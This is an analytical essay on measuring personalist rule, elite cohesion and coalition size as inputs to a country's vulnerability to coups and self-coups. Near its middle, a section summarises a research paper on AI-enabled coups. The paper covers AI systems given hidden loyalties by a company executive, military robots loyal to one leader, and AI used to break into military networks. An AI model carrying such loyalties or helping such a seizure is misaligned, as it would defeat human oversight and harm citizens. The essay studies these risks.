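# Measuring personalist rule and elite concentration as inputs to a country's vulnerability to a seizure of power

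## What a seizure of power is and how concentration is counted

A seizure of power is the taking or extending of control over a state by illegitimate means. Outsiders such as insurgents can seize power, and so can insiders such as army officers or the leader already in office. Political scientists have compiled lists of seizures for decades, mostly to explain why some governments last and others fall. These lists are also useful for rating countries by how easily a small group could seize power in them. Such a rating also needs a measure of how concentrated power already is. Four obvious candidates are the degree to which one person rules (personalism), the distribution of wealth, the ownership of news media, and control of the companies that build a country's AI systems.

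Concentration matters because nobody seizes a state alone. A plotter or a president needs other people to act, or at least to stand aside, and any of them may refuse. The question for each form of concentration is therefore whether it reduces the number of people who have to agree.

### Coups, self-coups and seizures that rely on AI

In a coup, insiders illegally and openly remove a country's leader. Scholars differ mainly over who counts as an insider. Samuel Finer, an early writer on soldiers in politics, counted only the armed forces, while Powell and Thyne (2011) count any elite within the state apparatus, civilian or military. Rank also matters because a captain, who lacks a general's chain of command, has to recruit supporters. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, separate coups "from above", in which leading officers move against civilian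 elites and security personnel loyal to the incumbent, from coups by lower ranks.

In a self-coup, a sitting leader acts illegally against other parts of the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or gain power. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, described self-coups this way in Asia Times in December 2024. Their examples include Kais Saied, who dismissed Tunisia's parliament in 2021 and was still president three years later.

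Many leaders achieve the same result gradually, through steps that are at least formally legal. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, reserves the term "self-coup" for rapid moves and calls incremental, quasi-legal ones "incumbent takeovers", but accepts that the two overlap. When estimating vulnerability, it makes sense to treat both as self-coups, since both leave a leader with fewer limits and both depend on who cooperates. The counts still vary considerably with the definition. Goldsmith verifies 147 rapid self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright count 46 since 1945, but include only those by democratically elected leaders. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, finds 83 "autocoups" from 1945 to 2023, and includes a case only if the leader tried to stay in office beyond the original limit. Zhu therefore excluded 229 of the 279 cases in an earlier dataset,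 because the leaders had gained power without extending their time in office.

Which well-known cases count depends on the definition. Chin and Wright leave out Evo Morales, who won court approval in 2017 to escape Bolivia's term limits, because he followed a constitutional procedure. Zhu treats pressing a court to reinterpret term limits as a standard autocoup method. Alberto Fujimori made the Spanish word *autogolpe* famous in 1992, when he closed Peru's Congress and suspended its constitution. Yet Zhu does not code an autocoup until the 1993 constitution, which allowed him to run again.

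A seizure that relies on AI differs from these in that AI systems do work that people would otherwise have to agree to do, such as reading intercepted messages, processing arrest orders or piloting drones. The people behind it may be officers, a sitting president or outsiders such as the managers of a company, so a coup or a self-coup can also rely on AI. In any given case, it is useful to ask how much of the work AI systems did.

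### Whose cooperation a seizure needs

"Wider cooperation" means help from people outside the small group that plans the seizure. Soldiers and police are the obvious examples, and not only in coups. GIGA, a German research institute, reports a scholarly consensus that a self-coup succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security sector. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* notes that elected leaders who undermine democracy from within often have military help.

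Party colleagues matter most in a gradual seizure of power. An elected leader who wants to abolish term limits or subdue the judiciary usually has to change the constitution, and *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019) considers the legislature's complicity usually essential for that. Officials are also needed to certify results, issue orders and pay wages. Financiers can fund a campaign or a militia, and broadcasters decide whose announcement the country hears. Technical staff keep networks, payment systems and AI systems running, and could in principle switch them off.

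According to Chin and Wright, most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, apparently without first securing the support of his own party's leaders. Within hours, 18 of the party's 108 legislators joined the vote to end martial law.

A plotter needs two kinds of cooperation. Some people have to act, like the clerk who processes the order, while others only have to not intervene, like the regiment that stays in barracks. If an AI system takes over the clerk's job, the clerk can no longer obstruct the seizure by stopping work, but can still leak the order or join a crowd outside the ministry. The regiment can also still march against the plotter. So a count of jobs that AI could do would overstate how much cooperation a plotter can do without, unless the same systems also deter or defeat people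 who resist.

### How democracies have ended

For most of the history of democracy, military coups were the main threat to it. In Good Authority's *The hunt for stable democracy*, Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008 and attributed 55 (61 percent) to coups and 27 (30 percent) to takeovers by the executive.

Before 2000, coups caused more democratic breakdowns than incumbents did, but the order has since reversed. *Democracy under Threat* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes 64 percent of the breakdowns of the 2010s to incumbents and 36 percent to coups. CNAS takes these figures from an article that Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz published in December 2016, so they cannot cover the last three years of the decade.

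Svolik's 2019 count attributes an even larger share to incumbents. Freedom House, an American organization, grades countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Svolik took all 197 downgrades from Free or Partly Free between 1973 and 2018 and sorted them by cause. Executive takeovers account for 88 and military coups for 46. Much of the rest is civil conflict, general instability, or further tightening by unelected rulers. Since the 2000s, takeovers have made up four in every five breakdowns. The difference between that share and 64 percent probably reflects the different periods and starting points, since Svolik's list includes countries that were only Partly Free before the downgrade.

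The share of self-coups also rises when coups become rarer, so a rising share does not by itself mean more self-coups. Chin and Wright's data suggest that the number of self-coups has grown too, since a third of their 46 cases, or about 15, fall in the decade before December 2024.

It is harder to establish how democratic breakdowns since 2016 split between coups and other causes. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016, but these totals don't show what caused the changes. The 2025 figure is also uncertain. Allowing for countries close to the dividing line, V-Dem gives a range of 74 to 95, the top of which equals the 2016 peak. The *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies that went no further, with coverage through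 early 2026. Because the list covers every type of regime, it would need further sorting before it could be used to count the democratic breakdowns caused by coups.

The limited evidence on whether elected leaders or soldiers pose the greater threat to democracy varies by region. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, lists 24 democracies that had suffered serious erosion by 2024. Twelve of them, including Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela, became electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but don't meet the standard of a democracy. Stokes (2026), in *Why Elected Leaders Subvert Democracy*, likewise argues that the main threat today comes from elected officials rather than military coups. In West Africa, however, coups remain a threat. Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups* says juntas have recently toppled elected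 governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger, and special-forces soldiers tried to do the same in Benin in December 2025. Semafor's *Sahel coups push Africa to top of global democratic declines, report finds* (2026) reports that International IDEA, an intergovernmental body, links the sharpest African democratic declines from 2019 to 2024 to military takeovers.

These lists can't be combined into a new percentage, because Kaufman's cases go back to 1998 and an elected government is not always a democratic one. The 64 to 36 split is best read as a figure for the early 2010s. There is good reason to think that incumbents still account for the larger share worldwide, but the ratio should not be applied to the Sahel.

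Coups and incumbent takeovers also need separate scores. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), a statistical study of democratic survival, finds that the two risks change differently as a democracy ages and depend on different factors. About half of coup attempts succeed (54 percent in the Cline Center's list, excluding conspiracies), compared with 77 percent of Zhu's autocoups and more than four in five of Chin and Wright's self-coups. Zhu argues that incumbents have an advantage because they can already use the state's resources and institutions, can move gradually, and can often make the takeover look legal.

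### Counting who holds what

People call power "concentrated" when one person holds a lot of it, when a few people hold most of it, or when the few who hold it can act as one. Each of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own measure.

The simplest measure is the top share, the percentage that the largest holder has, but it leaves out all the other holders. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to describe markets, includes every holder by adding up the squares of their percentage shares. It ranges from near 0, when there are many small holders, to 10,000, when there is only one. Squaring gives large holders extra weight, so a 30 percent share adds 900 points while a 10 percent share adds 100.

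The minimum winning coalition is the smallest group whose combined resources are enough to take or hold power. The concept comes from formal models of how leaders stay in power. With a single resource and a threshold of one half, the coalition consists of the largest holders, added in descending order until their combined share passes 50 percent.

| Shares, in percent | Top share | HHI | Holders needed to pass half |
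|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 30 | 2,250 | 2 |
| 40, and six of 10 | 40 | 2,200 | 3 |
| 51, and forty-nine of 1 | 51 | 2,650 | 1 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 2 |

The first two rows have almost the same HHI, and the second country looks more concentrated by top share. Yet two people can hold more than half between them in the first country (30 and 25 make 55), while it takes three in the second, because 40 and 10 make exactly 50. In the last two rows, an even split between two holders produces an HHI nearly twice that of the country where one person has 51 percent, although only the person with 51 percent can act without anyone else's agreement. A rating that used the HHI alone would put those two countries in the wrong order.

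Using half as the threshold is a convention, and the right threshold depends on the resource. If a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes, a coalition needs three holders in the first row and four in the second. One resource also cannot always be exchanged for another. A person with 40 percent of a country's wealth may not command any soldiers. A coalition that holds enough of one resource may be unable to seize power because it lacks another, so the figures in the last column are at best a lower limit on the number of people a real seizure would need.

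These calculations do not measure the third sense of concentration, which political scientists discuss as elite cohesion: how few distinct interests those who share power have, and so how easily they can act together. Suppose that in the first row the holders of 30 and 25 are enemies. No other pair passes half, so the smallest workable group grows from two to three. Or suppose that in the second row two of the small holders are relatives of the largest and do as they are told. Then one person controls 60 percent, and the count should be one instead of three. The shares on paper stay the same in both cases. To correct for cohesion, an analyst has to find out who is related to, employed by or afraid of whom, and that information is seldom recorded with the shares.

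### What a high figure can mean

Suppose one company has 40 percent of the television audience in each of three countries, so the top share is the same in all three. In the first country, the president owns the company and can use it to gain more power. In the second, the president's strongest opponent owns it, so it is an obstacle to the president. In the third, the president's friends bought it cheaply after the government withdrew the previous owner's license, so the concentration is evidence of a seizure of power that is already under way or finished.

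The same ambiguity applies to every measure of concentration. Kaufman endorses, with reservations, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's argument that economic development spreads resources beyond the state and so makes it harder for a leader to monopolize control. On that view, concentrated wealth is a warning sign. But large independent fortunes are also resources beyond the state, and an owner rich enough to fund an opposition may be one of the people able to stop a president. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for wealth, media and control of a party.

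Dates help distinguish warning signs of a seizure of power from its effects. According to CNAS, Viktor Orbán gained control over his party's local leaders and parliamentary candidates in Hungary between 2002 and 2010, while he was out of office, and only afterwards changed the constitution in ways that weakened the Constitutional Court and the independent media. Measuring his control over the party in 2009 would have given a warning, while measuring the weakness of the Hungarian press in 2015 would mostly have recorded what he had already done.

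Success rates also need careful interpretation. All ten leaders in Zhu's data who tried to remove term limits succeeded, and all three who refused to accept an election result failed. Zhu concludes that the outcome depends on how far the incumbent controls the courts, the legislature and the means of force, and much less on how flagrant the breach is. That is plausible, but a leader who can abolish term limits without effective opposition has probably already completed most of the seizure, and a measure of concentration taken just before the announcement would "predict" success for that reason alone.

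The date of a seizure of power also depends on how it is defined. In Zhu's dataset, Fujimori's autocoup in Peru comes after the end of 1992, but it can also be dated to the closing of Congress earlier that year. A score of his personal control at the end of 1992 would look like a successful forecast under Zhu's date, but under the earlier date it would describe the autocoup's result.

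## Models of how many people a seizure needs

Adding up the largest shares until they pass half gives a number of people, but it does not explain why those people would work together or what would stop them from turning on one another afterwards. Several theories of how leaders gain and keep power address both questions. They differ on how many supporters a leader needs and on whether a larger group of supporters makes a leader weaker or safer.

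### Selectorate theory

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the best known of these theories in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They divide a country's people into nested groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with at least a formal say in choosing the leader. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk about the theory, gives the examples of citizens who vote, shareholders in a company and the Saudi royal family. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

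When W is small, a leader can keep supporters content with private goods, such as contracts or well-paid posts. When W is large, there are too many supporters to reward individually, and the leader has to spend more on public goods that benefit everyone.

The ratio of W to S also matters, because it affects loyalty. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) explains that a rival can promise great rewards to anyone who helps him, but once in office he may replace his helpers with people he trusts more. Suppose the leaders of two countries each need 100 supporters. One picks them from a selectorate of 200, the other from a selectorate of 10,000. If a rival takes over and later fills his coalition at random, a supporter who defected to him has a one in two chance of a place in the first country and a one in a hundred chance in the second. If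 a place is worth $100,000 a year, the defector can expect $50,000 in the first country and only $1,000 in the second. The second leader can therefore pay supporters much less and still keep them. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020) calls this a "norm of loyalty".

When W is small, a few people could bring the leader down, but if W is also small relative to S, they seldom want to because they fear exclusion. That fear also helps a leader who is planning a self-coup. If hundreds of colonels would like to be generals, a general who refuses an illegal order knows that he is easy to replace.

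Supporters remain loyal only as long as they expect the leader to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Robert Mugabe, who kept the support of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed. His supporters turned on him when his health declined and they feared that his wife would succeed him.

Nobody has a list of the people in each country's winning coalition, so researchers usually estimate its size, W, from institutions. The 2003 measure relies heavily on Polity IV, a dataset that grades countries by how democratic they are. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, point out that this W has a correlation of 0.8 with democracy, so an apparent effect of coalition size may be an effect of democracy. The correlation between W and W/S is 0.99, so in practice the data cannot separate the size of the coalition from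 the ratio that is supposed to produce loyalty.

Clarke and Stone mainly criticized how the 2003 book handled the overlap between W and democracy. The book used W and S to predict each country's level of democracy, then controlled only for the part of democracy that this prediction missed. As a result, everything W and democracy have in common was attributed to W. Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out altogether. When they controlled for democracy itself and re-estimated 70 of the book's results, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. For example, the book had linked larger coalitions to higher government spending, but the corrected estimate linked them to lower spending. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism of the technique but reported that new tests without it still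 supported the theory.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since built a new W from V-Dem's expert ratings. It has four components: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the absence of barriers to forming parties, and the openness of succession. The last is low where leaders inherit office or come from inside the army or a single party. They put the four on a common scale, average them, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The score measures how open the coalition is to new members, so a score of 0.3 doesn't give the number or share of people a leader needs.

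*Power Tool or Dull Blade*, an article on selectorate theory in autocracies, raises the more basic objection that the two concepts are hard to apply where formal rules for replacing a leader are missing or don't matter. This is the case in many countries where a small group already rules.

Researchers can also ask experts directly. In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) used the judgments of about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size of the coalitions behind some 2,000 regimes since 1789. A group belongs to the coalition only if it supports the regime and losing its support would substantially raise the chance that the regime falls. The second condition makes a considerable difference. In Rwanda in 1980, another dataset put President Juvénal Habyarimana's bloc of supporters at 62 percent of the population, but the experts' score for the coalition that kept his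 regime in power was 0.40, about half the global median of 0.77. Knutsen and colleagues also find that institutions explain only part of the variation among autocracies, so a W estimated from institutions contains considerable error.

Even a good estimate of coalition size may be little help in assessing the risk of a coup. In *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) report that regimes with larger coalitions last longer because they are less likely to fall to popular uprisings. Larger coalitions do not appear to make regimes less likely to break down through military coups or self-coups. The paper's summary lists vulnerability to coups as a consequence of narrow coalitions, but its estimates for coalition size don't support that claim.

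Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give one reason coups are hard to predict from any such measure. A leader who sees a coup coming will purge the likely plotters, and if the purge works, the coup never happens. They find that the estimated risk of a coup or revolution predicts institutional changes at least as well as the events themselves do. In a country with a small coalition and no recent coups, the leader may therefore have already purged the likely plotters.

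### When the strongest actor loses

Selectorate theory treats supporters as largely interchangeable. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) gives each person a different amount of power and models who ends up ruling when nobody can make a binding promise. Under majority rule, any group with more than half the total power can expel everyone else, leaving them with nothing. The remaining members can then expel one another by the same rule. Everyone looks ahead, wants to avoid expulsion, and prefers a coalition in which his or her own share of power is larger.

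Two people with unequal power cannot form a lasting coalition, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and can expel the other. Therefore, nobody will join a pair as its weaker member.

In a group of three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5, expelling someone takes more than 6, half their total of 12. No one has that much alone, but any two do together (3 and 4 make 7, for example). The weaker member of any pair would refuse to act, though, because the stronger would then expel them, so the three stay together.

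Then add a fourth person with a power of 10. The total rises to 22, and it now takes more than 11 to expel anyone. The strongest person falls just short and needs an ally, but every possible alliance has the same problem:

| Allies of the person with 10 | Total power of the coalition | Half of that total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 18 | 9 |
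| 4 and 5 | 19 | 9.5 |

In each of these coalitions, the person with 10 has more than half the power and could expel the allies once they had served their purpose. The allies foresee this and refuse to join. Together, the people with 3, 4 and 5 have 12, which is enough to expel the strongest person and leave that person with nothing. Afterwards, the three have the same reasons as before to stay together.

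This is a problem for anyone who uses the largest share as a sign of risk. The strongest person has 45 percent of the power, and the HHI is about 3,100, higher than in most of the examples given earlier. An index would flag this person as the likely ruler, but in the model he or she loses. If the 10 rises to 13, the total becomes 25, and the strongest person has 52 percent and can expel the others without help. This gain of seven percentage points turns the loser into the sole ruler, while a rise from 30 to 37 percent might change nothing. The outcome depends on whether the largest holder has passed the threshold and, if not, whether the others can combine.

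Whether the weaker people can combine depends on how evenly matched they are. Suppose the powers are 3, 4, 8 and 10. The three weaker people still have more than half the total, with 15 out of 25, but the one with 8 would then dominate the other two, so those two won't take part. The stable coalition is now 3, 8 and 10, which includes the strongest person.

The model also changes the count for the first country in the earlier table, where the shares were 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. The simple count was two because the two largest holders have 55 percent between them, but the holder of 25 would refuse to be alone with someone stronger. Several groups of three are both large enough and safe for their members. The group of 25, 20 and 10 has the least total power, so each of its members gets a larger share than in any of the other groups. The count therefore rises to three, and the group excludes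 the largest holder.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that everyone knows how much power everyone else has and that expulsion is complete. If a constitution or a party can enforce promises, a weak actor may be able to join the strongest one safely. The strongest actor may also act before the others have time to talk. The model shows that a share of power below half can also unite the others against its holder, but it does not show that a dominant general or tycoon is harmless.

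### Coups as coordination problems

The people in this model know who will side with whom, but officers in the middle of a coup usually don't. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what they expect most others to do. According to a review in Australian Outlook, he argues that neither brute force nor popularity decides the outcome.

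An officer who hears of a coup has to choose a side before knowing whether it will succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that this is hard to judge from the ground and that choosing wrongly is extremely dangerous.

Expectations can outweigh preferences in an officer's decision to join a coup. Suppose a colonel would prefer the government to survive. Staying loyal while the coup fails is worth 3 to him, joining a successful coup is worth only 1, and ending up on the losing side is worth −5 whether he joined or stayed loyal. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining is worth 6p − 5 on average and staying loyal is worth 3 − 8p, so joining is better once p is above four sevenths, or about 57 percent. Above that threshold he will join a coup he opposes, and a coup that every colonel opposes can succeed if they all think it is likely to.

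Plotters therefore try to create the impression that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". He told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that they do this by seizing the major television or radio stations and shutting down the ones they aren't using. A broadcast has an advantage over private telephone calls because an officer who hears it also knows that the other officers are hearing it. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on how public rituals create such knowledge.

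Singh also finds that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. Besides having a chain of command, generals may find it easier to convince others that the army is on their side.

On this account, the number of people a coup needs is not fixed. The planners can be very few if a much larger group believes resistance is pointless. A count of who commands which troops does not measure that belief. Two countries with identical armies may differ in how easily a handful of officers could address all the others at once, and in how easily the government could reply. The plotters can also lose their advantage quickly if loyal commanders show that they are still in control, because hesitant officers then return to the government's side, thinking it pointless to oppose it.

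### Sharing power and acting together

Elites who want to stop a leader also have to coordinate, often over years and under the eyes of the secret police. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that their ability to do so depends on two things. One is power-sharing, meaning elites' access to state positions and resources that the leader cannot easily take away. The other is cohesion, or how few distinct interests they represent. He combines the two in a formula:

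Elite collective action = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

Suppose that power-sharing and cohesion both run from 0 to 1. An elite with power-sharing of 0.8 and cohesion of 0.2 scores 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96. An elite with power-sharing of 0.5 and perfect cohesion scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The second elite has much less power, yet it is slightly more able to act against the leader. Cohesion can at most double the score, so a perfectly united elite with power-sharing of 0.3 scores only 0.6. If power-sharing is zero, cohesion adds nothing. Kaire's example is North Korea, where a single party holds what power the leader does not, but the leader shares very little.

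Kaire gives two reasons why divisions protect a dictator. First, army officers and party officials who seldom meet in private may never learn that both groups want the dictator gone. Second, even if they do learn it, the weaker faction has reason to fear that the stronger one will take everything afterwards, so staying with the dictator may be safer. The weaker actors in the example with powers of 3, 4, 8 and 10 face the same danger.

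Kaire expects a dictator who shares power with many different groups to be safer than one who shares it with a few. This contradicts selectorate theory, which associates a larger coalition with a more constrained leader. In Mexico, the ruling PRI opened the political system to genuine opposition parties and strengthened local authorities through reforms in 1977 and 1983. More groups had access to the state, but they had less in common, and later presidents could push aside union leaders and oil-industry elites whose support had once been indispensable.

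To measure power-sharing and cohesion, Kaire collected yes-or-no indicators for 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017. The power-sharing indicators include a politically influential military, a ruling party that existed before the leader and can outlast him, a legislature with some real independence, and local governments. The cohesion indicators include a unified military command, a legislature that votes as a bloc, and the absence of internal conflict. Cohesion also counts as higher if the army or a party is influential, but not both.

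He then estimated each trait with an item response model. In the standard version, an indicator has the same threshold and weight everywhere. Kaire let both vary from one regime to another, because a legislature may restrain the leader in one country and merely applaud him in the next. For regime j, indicator k and year t, the log-odds that the indicator is present are

α_jk θ_jt − β_jk

where θ is the hidden trait, β is the threshold, and α is the weight, or how closely the indicator follows the trait. Each α and β consists of an average for all regimes plus a deviation for the regime in question.

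In a simulation, the standard model estimated the hidden trait with 20 percent more error than Kaire's model. But he designed the simulated data so that the indicators' meaning varied, so the test measures how much error comes from ignoring such variation, not how much variation exists in real regimes. In the real data, power-sharing and cohesion correlate at only 0.23, so they are worth measuring separately.

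Kaire repeated two earlier studies with his measure. The first, by Erica Frantz and colleagues, had linked personalism to repression. It used an index that Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Frantz had coded from the histories of dictatorships. For the years 1949 to 2008, Kaire's measure predicted respect for human rights better than that index and another by Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner. The relationship still appeared with his measure in samples with only 40 percent of the data, but no longer appeared with the other two. The second study, by Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer, had found that stronger parties and legislatures in autocracies were associated with more private domestic investment, but not with more foreign investment. With Kaire's measure, stronger elites were associated with more foreign investment as well, which was not the case with either of the other two indexes.

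These are good signs that the measure captures how far elites restrain a leader, but neither study is about seizures of power. Kaire also chose the formula himself rather than estimating it from the data. His definition of cohesion can be awkward in a rating of vulnerability. He counts independent courts, business groups and independent media companies as sources of division because they pull members of the elite in different directions, but a court's independence is valuable because it helps the court stop a president.

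A high score should also lower a country's estimated risk of a self-coup but raise its estimated risk of a coup, because elites restrain a leader through their ability to remove him. In Zimbabwe, Mugabe stayed in power for decades by making concessions to officers and party officials, and those concessions eventually made them strong enough to oust him. A rating that averaged the two risks would hide both effects.

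### Why different resources cannot be added

The coalition model gives each person a single quantity of power, but a seizure usually takes several kinds. Suppose that it needs force, administration and communications, and that control of more than half of each is enough. A general who controls 90 percent of the force, 40 percent of the administration and 20 percent of the communications averages 50 percent. A president who controls 51 percent of each averages 51 percent. Although their averages are almost the same, the president can act alone, while the general needs help with both administration and communications because extra force can't replace either.

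Measuring each resource separately is better than averaging them, but it can still miss the most important fact. In both countries below, the largest holder of each resource has 60 percent of it, and several small holders share the rest.

| | Force | Administration | Communications | People who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | A general | An interior minister | A media owner | 3 |
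| Country B | The president | The president | The president | 1 |

The top shares are the same in both countries, and if the small holders' shares are too, so is the HHI for each resource. A researcher who studied the army, the civil service and the media separately would therefore rate the two countries the same. But three people have to agree to a seizure in Country A, while the president of Country B doesn't need the agreement of any other major holder. To see this difference, the researcher has to match names across the lists of who holds each resource.

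There is some evidence that the mix of resources matters in practice. Kiflemariam and Knutsen report that a regime supported by one social group has about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the following year. The chance is below 4 percent for a regime with the same number of supporters spread across ten or more groups. They suggest that groups with different resources, such as money, weapons or organization, help a regime deal with different threats.

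A seizure of power in Country A may need fewer than three people. If the general can send soldiers to the television station, he may not need the media owner's consent. Money can also buy loyalty in a ministry. But soldiers who occupy a studio may not know how to broadcast, and officials who obey at gunpoint may work slowly or lose documents. An analyst therefore has to judge how easily one resource can replace another in that country.

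### If AI systems replace supporters

All of these models assume that a ruler or plotter needs other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this may stop being true. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders limits what he can do. If AI systems could do all their work and one person could make those systems loyal to himself, he would no longer have to win over or pay human supporters.

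The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist that military robots put his orders first. An executive at an AI company might build hidden loyalties into its systems, which would pass them on to the systems they help develop, including some that the army later buys. A small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons or break into military networks. The whole army would not have to consist of machines, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of it.

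In selectorate theory's terms, W could shrink to a single person. In the coalition model, suppose the person with 10 acquires obedient machines worth another 3. He then has 13 out of 25, more than half, and the machines would not switch sides. They could also act together without having to guess what the others would do. Human officers would still have to decide whether to fight them.

The argument depends on AI systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as military planning, administration and hacking, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. The authors said in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time but plausible within five or ten years. The routes that rely on openly or secretly loyal AI also require governments and armies to give such systems important work. The authors don't assume that there is only one leading AI company, that the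 country is a dictatorship, or that developers have worked out how to make AI systems do what people want.

The paper responds to several objections. Armies are cautious about new weapons, but competition between countries could hurry deployment, especially in a crisis. There will be pressure to make AI systems obey the law, but it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do when officials disagree about what is legal. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties may also improve, though auditors could have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. The paper concedes that a small group would find it hard to take over if everyone had access to the same capabilities, so much of the risk depends on how concentrated that access becomes.

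People also have to put the AI systems in place. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president orders the executive branch to use AI systems that prioritize his instructions. Officials resign in protest and the media object, but the courts allow the plan to go ahead. Judges, procurement officials and engineers could all have refused at that stage. AI may thus move the need for cooperation earlier instead of removing it. That could still help the leader, because an engineer who installs an administrative system may not know that it will later process illegal arrest orders, whereas a clerk who receives such an order can see what it is.

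AI systems may also refuse an illegal order, and researchers have begun to test how often current ones do. Even a system that usually refuses may offer little protection if the person giving the order can retrain or replace it, so it also matters who has the authority to do that and whose approval they need.

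## Personalism coded from the histories of dictatorships

Personalism is the degree to which one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces. A dictator who picks the generals, runs the secret police and appoints the party's leaders needs fewer people to agree to a seizure of power than one who has to bargain with them all. Personalism is therefore the form of concentration closest to the models of coalitions and loyalty. It is hard to observe because dictatorships seldom disclose who really decides, so researchers have to infer it from histories, biographies and news reports. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, presents the best-known index of this kind.

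### From fixed types to a yearly score

In 1999 Geddes sorted dictatorships into types according to whether the army, a single party or one person ultimately held power. Her scheme also allows mixtures, such as partly military and partly personal regimes, and later versions added monarchies. Each regime keeps the same label for as long as it lasts.

A fixed label cannot show a leader gaining power. Communist China is coded as a party regime throughout, even though Mao Zedong overruled his colleagues and Hu Jintao consulted his. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda recount Milan Svolik's deeper objection that the types measure different things. A general may rule through a party he dominates, so a coder who has to choose one label must weigh his military role against his party and his personal power. There is also no obvious year in which a party regime turns into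 a personalist one.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda reject two measures of personalism that other researchers have tried: the formal limits on the executive and the leader's time in office. Formal limits hardly vary among dictatorships, and long tenure is partly a result of having concentrated power, so it is a poor measure of that concentration.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore gave each dictatorship a separate score for every year. Their data cover 280 regimes in 118 countries from 1946 to 2010, with 4,591 yearly scores in total, or about 16 per regime on average. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu note in *The Personalist Penalty* (2025), a study of dictatorship and economic growth, that the data omit countries with fewer than a million people and have gaps for some larger ones. Each score describes the situation on January 1, so a purge in March 1977 first affects the score for 1978.

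### The eight indicators

The score is based on eight questions about what the leader has done or controls, four about the ruling party and civilian office and four about the security forces. The last column of the table is an interpretation and not part of the data.

| Indicator | The answer is yes if the leader | Who finds it harder to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty in office | makes access to high office depend on personal loyalty | Ministers and officials |
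| New party | founded a support party after taking power | Members of older parties |
| Party executive | controls appointments to the party's executive committee | Party leaders |
| Rubber stamp | has no such committee, or one that approves whatever he decides | Party leaders |
| Security apparatus | personally controls it | Police and intelligence officers |
| Military promotions | promotes loyal officers or those from his own group, or forces others to retire | Army officers |
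| Paramilitary force | created a militia, presidential guard or new security service loyal to himself | The regular army |
| Military purges | imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial | Army officers |

The answers can change during a leader's rule, as one did in Cuba. Fidel Castro gave civilian posts to loyalists in 1959, his first year in power, so the answer for "loyalty in office" is yes from the start. In 1961 he united the revolutionary factions in one organization under his leadership, so the answer for "new party" changes from no to yes.

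Other answers require more judgment. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda date Mao's personal control of the security forces to 1964 because he changed China's defense strategy that year. The change shows that he could overrule the generals, but not necessarily that he ran the police or the intelligence services. They also list Deng Xiaoping as purging in 1989 and describe the removal of reformers from the Communist Party, although the question is about officers. The coders may well have had arrests of officers in mind too. Even so, someone else coding from the same histories could reasonably answer differently.

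### From eight answers to one score

Simply counting the yes answers would treat every indicator as equally informative. Geddes, Wright and Frantz use a two-parameter item response model instead, which gives each indicator its own threshold and weight. The probability of a yes is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

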